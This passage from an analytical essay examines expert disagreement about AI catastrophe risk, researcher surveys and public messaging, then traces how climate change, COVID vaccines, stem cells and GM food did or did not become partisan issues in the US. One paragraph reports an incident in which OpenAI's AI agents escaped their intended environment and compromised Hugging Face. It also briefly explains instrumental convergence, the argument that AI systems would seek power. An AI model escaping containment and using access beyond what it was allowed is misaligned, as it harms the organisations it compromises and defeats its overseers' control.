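Expert disagreement has a less predictable effect on worry. The economist W. Kip Viscusi reported in 1997 that people who received conflicting estimates of a risk gave too much weight to the higher one. Disagreement over whether a danger exists gives people a reason to dismiss it, but if experts disagree only about its size, people still have reason to think about it.

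*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), with Yoshua Bengio at 20%. Someone who hears LeCun argue with Bengio may decide that the danger is speculative, while someone who hears Bengio argue with Yampolskiy may decide that the chance of catastrophe is at least 20%. A producer's choice of guests could therefore raise or lower the audience's worry.

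### What AI researchers believe

Giving both sides equal space is less misleading for AI than for climate change, because AI researchers are divided. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on which of three wordings they used.

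The researchers' estimates vary widely. For the most common wording of the question, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, pulled up by a minority who gave much higher numbers. Across the three wordings, 41% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Optimists and pessimists also overlap. On a broader question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

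Some critics say that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that extinction is a serious prospect, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that a single probability also hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In mid-2024 they asked researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing about AI that most worried them. Of the 3,718 who answered, 3% named existential risk and another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control and in line with human values. Larger shares named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

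The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. Newspapers could still report one survey as showing that researchers fear extinction and the other as showing that they don't.

Both surveys also depend on who chose to answer. Fewer than one in ten of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues invited did so, and people with strong views may be more willing to take part. In an extreme case, the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% in answer to nearly the same extinction question. They had chosen to attend and answered more than two years later, so little can be inferred from their answers about researchers in general, but the result is a reason to be cautious about small surveys of interested people.

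In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. The threshold for catastrophe was about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction.

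Researchers may also have become more cautious about the pace of development. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. The questions differ too much to measure any change.

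Experts may disagree partly because some are unfamiliar with the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the experts least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of all those surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to seek power and resources. But the causation could run the other way, because people who already worry about catastrophe are more likely to read about it. And 78% agreed that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the experts agreed more about taking the subject seriously than about how likely disaster is.

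Experts differ from the public more over AI's benefits than over its harms. In a 2025 Pew Research Center study, 56% of the 1,013 AI experts surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that both groups still wanted more regulation. They found a similar pattern when they compared researchers with British polling. 87% of the researchers and 57% of the British public thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, but both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the top three harms.

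### Why AI has no 97% message

It would be hard to write a message about expert agreement on AI risk like the one used for climate change. Climate scientists agree about something that is already happening and about its cause, whereas estimates of extinction risk from AI are forecasts about systems that mostly do not exist yet. Forecasters also choose different disasters, deadlines and assumptions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes three researchers' estimates of the chance of human extinction: more than 10% within a decade, about 50% with no stated deadline, and 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An average of these estimates would be meaningless because their deadlines and conditions differ.

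The most accurate short message might be that half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. That is alarming, but some people might find it reassuring because it implies that the typical researcher expects humanity to survive. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). "Somewhat likely" has no exact value, but few people would use it for 5%. The climate message works on people who underestimate how much scientists agree, whereas an accurate AI message would reach many people who are already more pessimistic than most researchers.

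Experts agree more on what to do. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out research priorities shared by dozens of academics, company researchers and officials. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

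A campaign could quote any of these, but a list of signatures does not show how many colleagues declined to sign. The climate research also gives little reason to expect a message about urgency to have much effect. In the 27-country test, a second version of the message added that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis, and it worked no better than the original.

### The 2023 statement and its audience

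AI researchers and company leaders came closest to a consensus message on AI risk in May 2023, when hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, as with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

The research organization Rethink Priorities polled Americans on the CAIS statement a few days later, and 59% agreed with it while 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023) reported that the most common objection, from 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, with many citing climate change. About 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Much of the opposition was therefore about priorities, and further evidence that experts agree on the danger would not have answered it. The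 poll had no comparison group that hadn't seen the statement, so it can't show whether the signatures changed anyone's mind.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that the statement and similar warnings failed to mobilize the public. It points out that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the statement, and that those for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about chatbots and teenage suicide appeared in August 2025. Around 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, but that share was not growing. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems.

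Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first explanation is somewhat too broad, since nuclear war is also a reminder of death and has produced mass movements. They reply that people in the 1980s had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities, but this reply relies mostly on the third explanation.

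They also tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

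This method ranks messages against one another but doesn't measure whether any of them changes people's views or gets them to sign a petition. A message could come last and still persuade many people. The finding is useful for a campaign that has to choose one theme, but it is weak evidence that warnings of extinction have no effect.

Events in 2026 count against the broader claim. After a researcher's resignation and a series of warnings from inside Anthropic and OpenAI that September, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 Americans for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted to continue. About half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% thought it was marketing. Among Kamala Harris's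 2024 voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, as did 60% of Trump's, even though Trump had dismissed such fears. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another September poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

These polls show that many people took the danger seriously, but not that they mobilized. SmarterArticles argues that people agree with the warnings but keep using chatbots. In the October 2025 survey, 85% of users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. AI became more prominent in politics, but not only because of concern about extinction. In June, before the September warnings, 74% of respondents in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) expected AI to become a more important political issue. Ortutay and Sanders reported that data centers were prominent in major midterm races, and a nearby data center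 is the kind of concrete concern that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend discussing.

The 2026 warnings also followed a real incident. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Trippenbach and colleagues had argued that people respond poorly to dangers with no precedent, and the escape was a partial precedent. They may well have been right about why the 2023 statement had so little visible effect, but wrong to conclude that the public could not be engaged on existential risk.

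## How climate change became a partisan issue

American voters divided over climate change while climate scientists were moving toward agreement, so a dispute among experts can't have caused the divide. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported a new consensus that the world was warming and that humans were causing it. Two years later, Democrats and Republicans still held much the same views on the subject. Their views have since split, and because pollsters tracked the change almost from the start, climate change is a good test of whether leaders caused the split.

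### From 5 points to more than 50

In autumn 1997, President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore, both Democrats, campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Many prominent Republicans expressed doubts about global warming. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) reports surveys of 688 adults in the weeks before the campaign and 725 others between December and February, after it ended. One question was whether the world's temperature had probably been rising over the past 100 years. The table shows how self-described strong Democrats and strong Republicans answered.

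| View | Strong Democrats, before and after | Strong Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world has probably been warming | 73%, 87% | 68%, 69% | 5, 18 |
| It will warm in the future | 75%, 77% | 66%, 55% | 9, 22 |
| The government should limit air pollution by businesses | 88%, 94% | 84%, 80% | 4, 14 |
| Countries that receive US aid should have to cut pollution | 74%, 84% | 67%, 70% | 7, 14 |

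In the public as a whole, belief that the world had been warming rose only from 77% to 79%, so a pollster who ignored party would have concluded that the campaign had done nothing. The change in each gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans is uncertain. If each survey reached about 120 of each, the margin of error on a change in the gap would be about 15 points, which is more than any of these changes. But all four gaps widened, and later polls show that they kept widening.

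*The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) tracks the partisan gap through Gallup polls of about 1,000 adults. Gallup asks when the effects of global warming will begin, and the next table shows the share who said they already had. The 2026 figures come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | What leaders did around that time |
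|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 | Clinton and Gore promote Kyoto |
| 2001 | 61% | 49% | 12 | President George W. Bush rejects Kyoto |
| 2006 | 70% | 45% | 25 | Gore releases his film *An Inconvenient Truth* |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 | Both presidential nominees favor action |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 | Congress fights over a bill to cap emissions |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | 34 | Donald Trump runs for president and calls climate change a hoax |
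| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 | Trump leaves climate agreements and weakens emission limits |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans on this question grew by 50 points, 30 because Democrats became more convinced and 20 because Republicans became less convinced. Up to 2008, most of the change came from Democrats, who rose by 24 points while Republicans fell by 6. Even a full explanation of why Republicans turned against climate science would therefore account for less than half of the growth in the gap.

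Republicans' views on the cause of warming have changed more than Democrats'. Gallup asks people whether rising temperatures are due more to "pollution from human activities" or to natural changes (wording quoted in the National Center for Science Education's *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup*). Between 2001 and 2026, the share who chose human activities rose from 72% to 90% among Democrats and fell from 52% to 28% among Republicans, widening the gap from 20 points to 62.

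Other pollsters find smaller gaps because they give respondents different answer choices. Kennedy and Pula (2026), in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, report a Pew Research Center survey from March 2026 that also let people say they were not sure or saw no solid evidence of warming. In that survey, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans attributed warming mostly to human activity. The 54-point gap was up from 46 points in 2016, entirely because more Democrats gave that answer. Resources for the Future's *Partisan Views* (2024), which continues the 1997 surveys, counts everyone who thinks humans are at least partly responsible and found a gap of only 25 points.

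Resources for the Future also averaged the partisan gap on the two questions it has asked in every survey, whether warming has been happening and whether humans have helped cause it. The average was 8 points in 1997 and 1998 and 30 in 2011. It then stayed between 24 and 28 until 2020, and reached 35 in 2024. The gap has widened in bursts, and their timing helps in comparing the possible causes.

### When the nominees agreed

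Republican leaders were still divided over climate change in the decade after 1997. Bush took the United States out of Kyoto in 2001, but according to The Week's *Americans are more polarized over climate change than abortion, polls suggest*, the leading senator calling for action around then was John McCain, also a Republican. When McCain was the Republican presidential nominee in 2008, he and Barack Obama held nearly identical positions on climate change, according to The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax?* (2016). Pacific Standard's *Climate Change Is Becoming a More Polarizing Topic* later recounted that Dunlap and McCright thought at the time that a McCain victory might change Republicans' minds and narrow the partisan gap.

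Obama won the 2008 election, and on the evening of his inauguration Republican leaders met to plan how to undermine his administration. In 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, began campaigning against his climate policy, and the bill to cap emissions later failed.

Public opinion around the 2008 election fits poorly with the theory that voters follow their leaders. In March 2008, when McCain had only just secured the nomination, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in belief that warming had begun was already 34 points. A year later, after a campaign in which the nominees agreed on climate change, that belief had fallen by 10 points among Republicans and 8 among Democrats, so the agreement seems to have done nothing to bring the parties together. The recession, which pushed other issues aside, probably contributed to the fall in both parties.

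### Reacting against Democrats

Republicans may have been responding less to McCain than to Gore. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula 2020) argues that cues from Democratic leaders made Republicans more skeptical of climate science. It tests this with an analysis of news coverage, a long record of public opinion and an experiment.

*Unbalanced*, a Breakthrough Institute essay for general readers, gives the main results of a study that used software to measure how often each party's leaders appeared in climate news and what message they gave. At various points Democrats appeared in more than half of climate stories, while Republicans appeared less and less often after 2001, eventually in fewer than 10%. Between 90% and 100% of Democrats' messages supported climate science or climate policy. Republicans' messages were mixed, with under 20% casting doubt on the science during Bush's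 presidency and over 40% opposing either the science or the policies in Obama's second term. So for years, Republicans who followed the news heard a clear message on climate mostly from Democrats.

Gore was an especially divisive messenger. In 2007, the year after his film came out, he featured in nearly a quarter of network television reports on climate change and in more than half of Fox News stories about it. Around the time of the film's release, 75% of Republicans viewed him unfavorably.

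To track public opinion, Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 polls into two measures of climate skepticism, an annual one from 1986 to 2014 and a quarterly one from 2001 to 2014. Pollsters rarely repeat a question often enough to cover so long a period. Researchers can get around this by comparing answers to each question only with earlier answers to the same question, then estimating the change over time that all the questions share.

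They then compared the timing of changes in the news with the timing of changes in opinion. In its simplest form, an analysis of this kind fits an equation such as

skepticism now = a × skepticism last quarter + b × Democratic cues last quarter + other influences

The first term accounts for how slowly opinion changes, since skepticism this quarter mostly resembles skepticism last quarter. If b is above zero, Republicans tend to be more skeptical than their earlier skepticism would predict after Democratic leaders have been prominent in the news. Merkley and Stecula found that Democratic cues did precede Republican skepticism, and were more strongly related to it than cues from Republican leaders were.

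This order of events makes it less likely that Democrats were speaking up in response to growing skepticism, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. When Congress takes up a climate bill, Democratic leaders talk about it, but companies also buy advertisements and talk radio hosts attack the bill. The advertisements and attacks, rather than the leaders' statements, could change Republicans' minds a few months later. Both data series are also short for this kind of analysis, with one covering 56 quarters and the other 29 years.

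In an experiment, Merkley and Stecula recruited 3,000 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly varied the party cues they saw, meaning signals of where a party's politicians stand. Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science became more skeptical of it. Because the cues were random, a common cause such as a bill in Congress or an advertising campaign can't explain this result.

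The experiment is better evidence that the reaction exists than that the reaction started the divide, because the experiment took place long after the parties had split. Guisinger and Saunders found that cues from the opposing party mostly repel people on issues that are already partisan. In 1997, strong Republicans moved away from Clinton's position on two of the four questions but not on the other two.

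The timing of the gap since then only partly fits the theory. Resources for the Future's average held steady through Trump's first term and reached its highest level under President Joe Biden, a Democrat, as one would expect if Republicans react to Democrats in power. But Gore's film came too late to have started the divide. On Gallup's question about whether the news exaggerates the seriousness of global warming, the gap grew from 10 points in 1997 to 38 in 2004, two years before the film. A reaction among Republicans also can't explain why Democrats became more convinced. The simplest explanation is that Democrats were following their own leaders, though they may also have been following the science.

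Independent evidence suggests that leaders mattered. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler 2017) compared doubts about climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives disagree with scientists. Conservatives who took in more political news were more likely to doubt climate change, but no more likely to doubt evolution. If attentive conservatives were simply reasoning from their values, they should have been more likely to doubt both. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap 2011) found a similar pattern with education, which was associated with stronger belief in global warming among Democrats but had a weaker or even negative association among Republicans.

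### Organized doubt, conservative media and party sorting

Dunlap and colleagues give much more weight to an organized campaign by fossil fuel companies, business groups, conservative think tanks and a small number of dissenting scientists. In their view, the campaign was fully under way in 2009, after Obama's election had alarmed its backers. The share of Americans who thought most scientists believed in global warming fell from 65% in 2008 to 52% in 2010.

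Merkley and Stecula reply that little of the campaign reached the public through the news. Between 1984 and 2014, people and groups who denied climate change appeared in no more than 25% of climate articles. Industry groups denied it in only 16% of their messages, mostly around the time of the Kyoto Protocol. Stories stressing scientific uncertainty fell from about 45% of coverage in 1997 to about 10% in 2014, while the partisan gap was widening.

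That is a strong objection to the idea that news reports of organized doubt persuaded Republican voters directly, but a weaker one to the idea that the campaign worked through other channels, such as advertisements, local protests or pressure on politicians. Merkley and Stecula accept that it may have influenced Republican officeholders. Dunlap and colleagues describe how Americans for Prosperity, a group funded by the industrialists Charles and David Koch, helped turn the Tea Party's general anger against climate legislation. The two accounts are compatible if organized groups influenced politicians, who then influenced voters, which is how Zaller now thinks partisan fights begin. This sequence also explains the sharp turn by Republican leaders after 2008 better than a theory about voters can.

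Conservative media probably did more to widen the partisan gap than to start it. In autumn 1997, Fox News was a year old and few households could watch it, although conservative talk radio already had a large audience. Fox has since been more likely than other outlets to carry attacks on climate science. *Elite influence on public attitudes about climate policy* (Van Boven and Sherman, 2021) describes a study of the Green New Deal, a Democratic plan for climate action and jobs. In 2018, voters in both parties supported the plan's components. As prominent Democrats spoke up for it over the following year, Republican opposition grew, especially among Fox viewers. People choose what to watch, so these viewers may already have differed from other Republicans. If Fox did change their minds, it may have done so partly by showing them Democrats they disliked.

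Climate change may also have become partisan as part of a general sorting of the parties, in which liberals became more consistently Democratic and conservatives more consistently Republican on many issues. In Congress, the difference between the parties' environmental voting records was modest in the 1970s and very large by 2015. Fewer Americans now call themselves Republicans, and the gap between the parties' views on climate would have grown if those who left were the ones most worried about it. None of these polls followed the same people over time, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from people changing their party affiliation.

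Sorting is usually slow, but the gaps of 1997 widened within about three months. The share of Republicans who thought warming had begun also rose from 29% in 2010 to 40% in 2012. It is unlikely that enough people joined or left the party in two years to produce that change.

### The policy or the party behind it

People may also deny a problem because they dislike the solution. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay call this solution aversion. A Republican who opposes regulation has a reason to doubt global warming if regulation is the only remedy proposed. The timing fits fairly well, because the partisan gap widened during the debates over Kyoto and the bill to cap emissions. Partisan disagreement clearly depends to some extent on the remedy. In 2024, 70% of Democrats and 16% of Republicans wanted the government to encourage the manufacture of electric cars, a gap of 54 points.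 The gap on tax breaks for capturing carbon from coal plants was only 5 points.

A policy's content and its sponsor usually come together, so Republicans who reject electric car subsidies may dislike the subsidies or the Democrats who promote them. *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) describes a 2014 national experiment that separated the two. Some respondents judged a cap-and-trade policy, which progressives have tended to favor. Others judged a revenue-neutral carbon tax, which puts a price on emissions without increasing the size of government and has appealed more to conservatives. The experiment also varied whether Democratic or Republican politicians proposed each policy.

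Both Democrats and Republicans supported either policy more when their own party proposed it. Dislike of the solution can't explain this, because the policy was the same whichever party proposed it. Interviews with four former members of Congress suggested that politicians behave similarly, according to a summary from the Association for Psychological Science.

Van Boven and his colleagues also asked respondents how much they thought ordinary Democrats and Republicans would support the policy. Respondents exaggerated how strongly each side would oppose the other's proposals, and those who expected their own party to oppose a policy tended to oppose it themselves. After the researchers accounted for these expectations, the politicians' positions no longer had a significant effect. Leaders may therefore influence voters by showing them what people like them are supposed to think. Van Boven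 and Sherman call this explanation tentative because the researchers randomized the politicians' positions but not respondents' beliefs about other voters.

A party's position on a real policy rarely varies in a way researchers can use, but in 2016 a carbon tax on the ballot in Washington State had supporters and opponents in both parties. Researchers could therefore truthfully show people either Democratic supporters and Republican opponents or the reverse. Democrats favored the tax more than Republicans did in both cases, but the difference was larger among people who saw Democratic supporters and Republican opponents. People who knew more about climate policy responded more to the cues. This seems to conflict with Tappin and McKay's finding that information weakens party cues, but Tappin and McKay gave people the information during an experiment. People who already know a lot about climate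 policy probably follow politics closely and may care more about their party.

In a follow-up article, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) reported that both belief in climate change and party mattered for support for climate policy in the 2014 experiment. Most Republicans in their samples agreed that climate change was happening, threatened people and was caused by humans, so disbelief alone could not explain why so many Republicans opposed climate policy. That level of agreement is well above what Gallup and Pew find, perhaps because some of the questions explained climate change, which tends to produce more agreement.

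### What a gap this wide requires

The history of climate change suggests that a partisan gap becomes very wide only when party leaders take clear and opposed positions. A clear position from one party may be enough at first, since the gap reached 34 points while Republican leaders were still giving mixed messages. It passed 40 points only after they had turned against climate policy.

Evidence from abroad also suggests that disagreement among elites shapes public views on climate change. In an Australian experiment that Van Boven and Sherman describe, Green and conservative voters moved further apart on renewable energy targets after learning that conservative leaders wanted to lower them, but closer together on emissions trading after learning that both major parties supported it. The left and right also disagree about climate change in Western Europe, though generally less than in America.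 A study of European Union countries found that the public took the threat more seriously when political leaders were united on environmental issues. This comparison is weaker evidence than the Australian experiment because countries differ in many other ways, including how much oil and coal they produce.

Parties can probably sustain opposed positions more easily when the remedies affect something a party already cares about. Environmental protection once had a fair amount of support in both parties, but lost much of its Republican support as the party came to oppose regulation in principle. Still, 54% of Republicans support US participation in international efforts on climate change. Among Republicans under 30, 48% say the federal government is doing too little about the climate, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. Republicans could also object to rules for AI companies as regulation,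 but they might not object to measures that protect children or jobs.

A wide partisan gap also takes years to develop. In experiments, the effects of a single cue fade within days, but American voters heard about Kyoto, then Gore, cap and trade, and the Green New Deal, usually from the same side. The gap in Gallup's polls took 11 years to grow from 4 points to 34, and another 18 to reach 54. A gap on AI that holds steady for a year or two would therefore be weak evidence of its size a decade later.

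## Technologies and health risks that did or did not divide the parties

Republicans and Democrats took decades to become as deeply divided over climate change as they are now. They divided over COVID-19 within months and have hardly divided over genetically modified food. The table compares five issues. A negative gap means more Republicans than Democrats hold the view. Because the questions differ between issues, and in some rows between dates, the table shows whether a gap exists more reliably than it shows which gap is largest.

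| Issue | Did party leaders take opposed positions? | Opinion beforehand | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Yes, during the 2020 campaign | New subject, broad early agreement | 5 (approve of canceling large gatherings, March 2020) | 34 (unvaccinated people likely to get the vaccine, spring 2021) |
| Childhood vaccines | Partly, with mixed messages from Republicans | Broad support, little related to party | Little or none (early 2010s) | 26 (parents confident that the vaccines work, 2025) |
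| Embryonic stem cell research | Yes, from the 2004 campaign | Slight majority in favor, little knowledge | About 0 (morally acceptable, 2002 to 2004) | 27 (same question, 2026) |
| Nuclear power | Not now, as leaders in both parties support it | Divided for decades | −16 (favor more plants, 2020) | −17 (same question, 2025) |
| Genetically modified food | No | Wary, little knowledge | Not significant (safe to eat, 2014) | 1 (worse for health, 2016) |

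### Stem cells before and after a campaign

Scientists hope to treat diseases with embryonic stem cells, which they obtain by destroying human embryos. Nisbet and Markowitz (2014), in *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*, recount that Republican leaders disagreed in 2001, when President George W. Bush was considering a ban on federal funding for research on these cells. Some supported funding, while others sided with religious groups that opposed it. In surveys from 2001 to 2003, party had no significant effect on support for funding once researchers accounted for religion and other differences.

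Democratic strategists then saw a chance to win over moderate Republicans, and John Kerry, the party's 2004 presidential nominee, promised to lift Bush's restrictions. Pollsters interviewed 425 registered voters in September and again after a debate in October. The share who knew that Kerry favored funding rose from 43% to 68%.

Gallup asks every May whether embryonic stem cell research is morally acceptable. Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to say yes from 2002 to 2004, according to Gallup (2007). *Americans OK With Using Embryos in Medical Research* (Gallup, 2005) reported that 72% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said yes in 2005, so a 25-point gap had opened during the year that included the 2004 campaign. Republican support stayed between 47% and 53% throughout, so most of the change came from Democrats. Strategists had picked the issue to attract Republicans,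 but it seems mainly to have moved Democrats toward Kerry's position.

The parties already differed before the campaign, though. In August 2001, 53% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans wanted the government to fund research on embryos created for that purpose, according to Gallup's *America* (2001). Religion may explain much of that difference, since the analyses that found no effect of party controlled for religion. The campaign probably widened the existing difference over funding and created a new one over the morality of the research.

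Even afterwards, people's general beliefs about science influenced their opinions more than party did. Nisbet and Markowitz found this by combining eight surveys from 2002 to 2010, with 8,015 respondents. Those who expected science to bring useful results tended to support the research, while those who thought science moved too fast or threatened traditional values tended to oppose it. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by these beliefs, and each group was fairly evenly split by party.

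### A vaccine gap that leaders only partly explain

In March 2020, 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of canceling large gatherings to slow the spread of COVID-19, according to *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). By that fall, during the presidential campaign, only about half of Republicans still supported travel restrictions, a smaller share than among Democrats. The following spring, 79% of unvaccinated Democrats and 45% of unvaccinated Republicans said they were likely to get the vaccine. These vaccine figures exclude people who had already had a shot, so the gap among all Americans may differ.

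Donald Trump endorsed the COVID-19 vaccine, so Republicans' reluctance to get it is hard to explain as copying him. Baxter-King and colleagues tested endorsements in October 2020, before any vaccine was available, by asking 14,946 people how likely they would be to get a free, safe and effective one. Telling people that Trump endorsed it lowered the share who said they were likely to get it by 9 percentage points. The endorsement put Democrats off and made strong Republicans somewhat keener. This partisan effect was large, but it ran in the opposite direction from the gap that appeared the next spring, when Republicans were more reluctant than Democrats.

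An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known expert on infectious disease, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference by party. By April 2021, after Trump had begun to attack him strongly, Fauci's endorsement no longer helped. This might mean that people had come to associate a neutral expert with a party. But the second experiment included only people who had not yet been vaccinated, who may have been harder to persuade from the start. Endorsements from Joe Biden and Barack Obama lowered intentions in this group by about 10 and 11 points, among both Democrats and Republicans, which surprised the researchers.

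A Republican leader could still persuade Republicans. In *Effects of Political versus Expert Messaging on Vaccination Intentions of Trump Voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues showed some Trump voters a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine. Their ratio of "yes" to "no" answers about getting fully vaccinated was 1.85 times the control group's. For those who heard a public health expert instead, it was 1.14 times the control group's, a difference that could be due to chance. The plausible range for Trump's effect is wide, from 1.01 to 3.40, so the experiment doesn't establish that he was more persuasive than the expert.

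*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026), a preprint posted with the American Political Science Association in August, tests whether the gap arises because Republicans and Democrats process misinformation differently or because they hear different things from their leaders. The researchers used a quota sample of US adults, recruited to match the population on chosen characteristics. They randomly assigned respondents to receive information about a new vaccine, misinformation about it, or misinformation followed by a correction from either Democratic or Republican leaders.

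The misinformation made people think the vaccine was more harmful, and its effect did not differ significantly by party. The corrections reduced perceived harm only when they came from leaders of the respondent's own party, and those corrections worked about equally well for Democrats and Republicans. The preprint attributes the gap more to years of messages from leaders than to a difference in how partisans reason.

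Every correction in that experiment came from one of the two parties, so the result doesn't show that a neutral correction would have failed. Baxter-King and colleagues found that neutral sources could change opinions. In June 2021, telling people that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a particular mask policy raised support for it by 6 points, about equally in both parties. Facts about the virus and the vaccines also moved both parties together when they had any effect.

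In the early 2010s, skepticism about vaccines was either unrelated to party or slightly more common on the cultural left. By the early 2020s, it was much more common among Republicans. *Using Panel Data to Analyze Partisan Changes in Vaccine Opinions* (2026), a preprint, points out that Republican leaders' messages on vaccines have been inconsistent, which makes it harder to argue that cues from leaders caused the shift.

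People may instead have carried their feelings about COVID-19 over to other vaccines. *Attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines may have "spilled over" to other, unrelated vaccines* compares surveys from before and after the pandemic. Liberals became more positive about vaccines for flu, measles and chickenpox, and conservatives became more negative, although those vaccines had not changed. If so, leaders could have created a partisan gap on a subject they had barely mentioned.

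Republican messages have since become more skeptical. The 19th (2025) reported that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's health secretary, has questioned the safety of the measles vaccine without evidence and with Trump's backing. It cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 71% of Democratic parents and 45% of Republican parents were extremely or very confident that childhood vaccines work. Fewer, 63% and 29%, were that confident that the vaccines go through enough safety testing. Politicians may be responding to the public as well as leading it. *Elected officials' online anti-vaccination statements respond to online engagement* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the reaction to officials' posts influences what they post.

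Even so, majorities in both parties say parents should have to vaccinate their children before sending them to school, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2026). Partisans can evidently differ widely in their confidence in a product and still mostly support the same rule.

### Experts and activists without a party

Scientific reviews have repeatedly found genetically modified (GM) food as safe as conventional food, while activists have warned against it for more than 20 years. The public has mostly agreed with the activists. In a 2014 Pew survey, 37% of Americans thought GM food was generally safe to eat and 57% thought it was unsafe, Agri-Pulse (2015) reported. Pew Research Center found no statistically significant difference between the parties. With 737 Republicans and 959 Democrats in the sample, the margin of error on the gap was about 5 points, so a small gap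 could have gone undetected, but not one as large as those on vaccines or stem cells.

Two years later, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats said GM food was worse for people's health, according to ZME Science. FoodNavigator-USA quoted Pew as calling attitudes to food issues "conspicuously not political". By October 2019, 51% of all adults thought GM food was worse for health, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020). So most of the public can distrust a technology that experts consider safe without the parties dividing over it.

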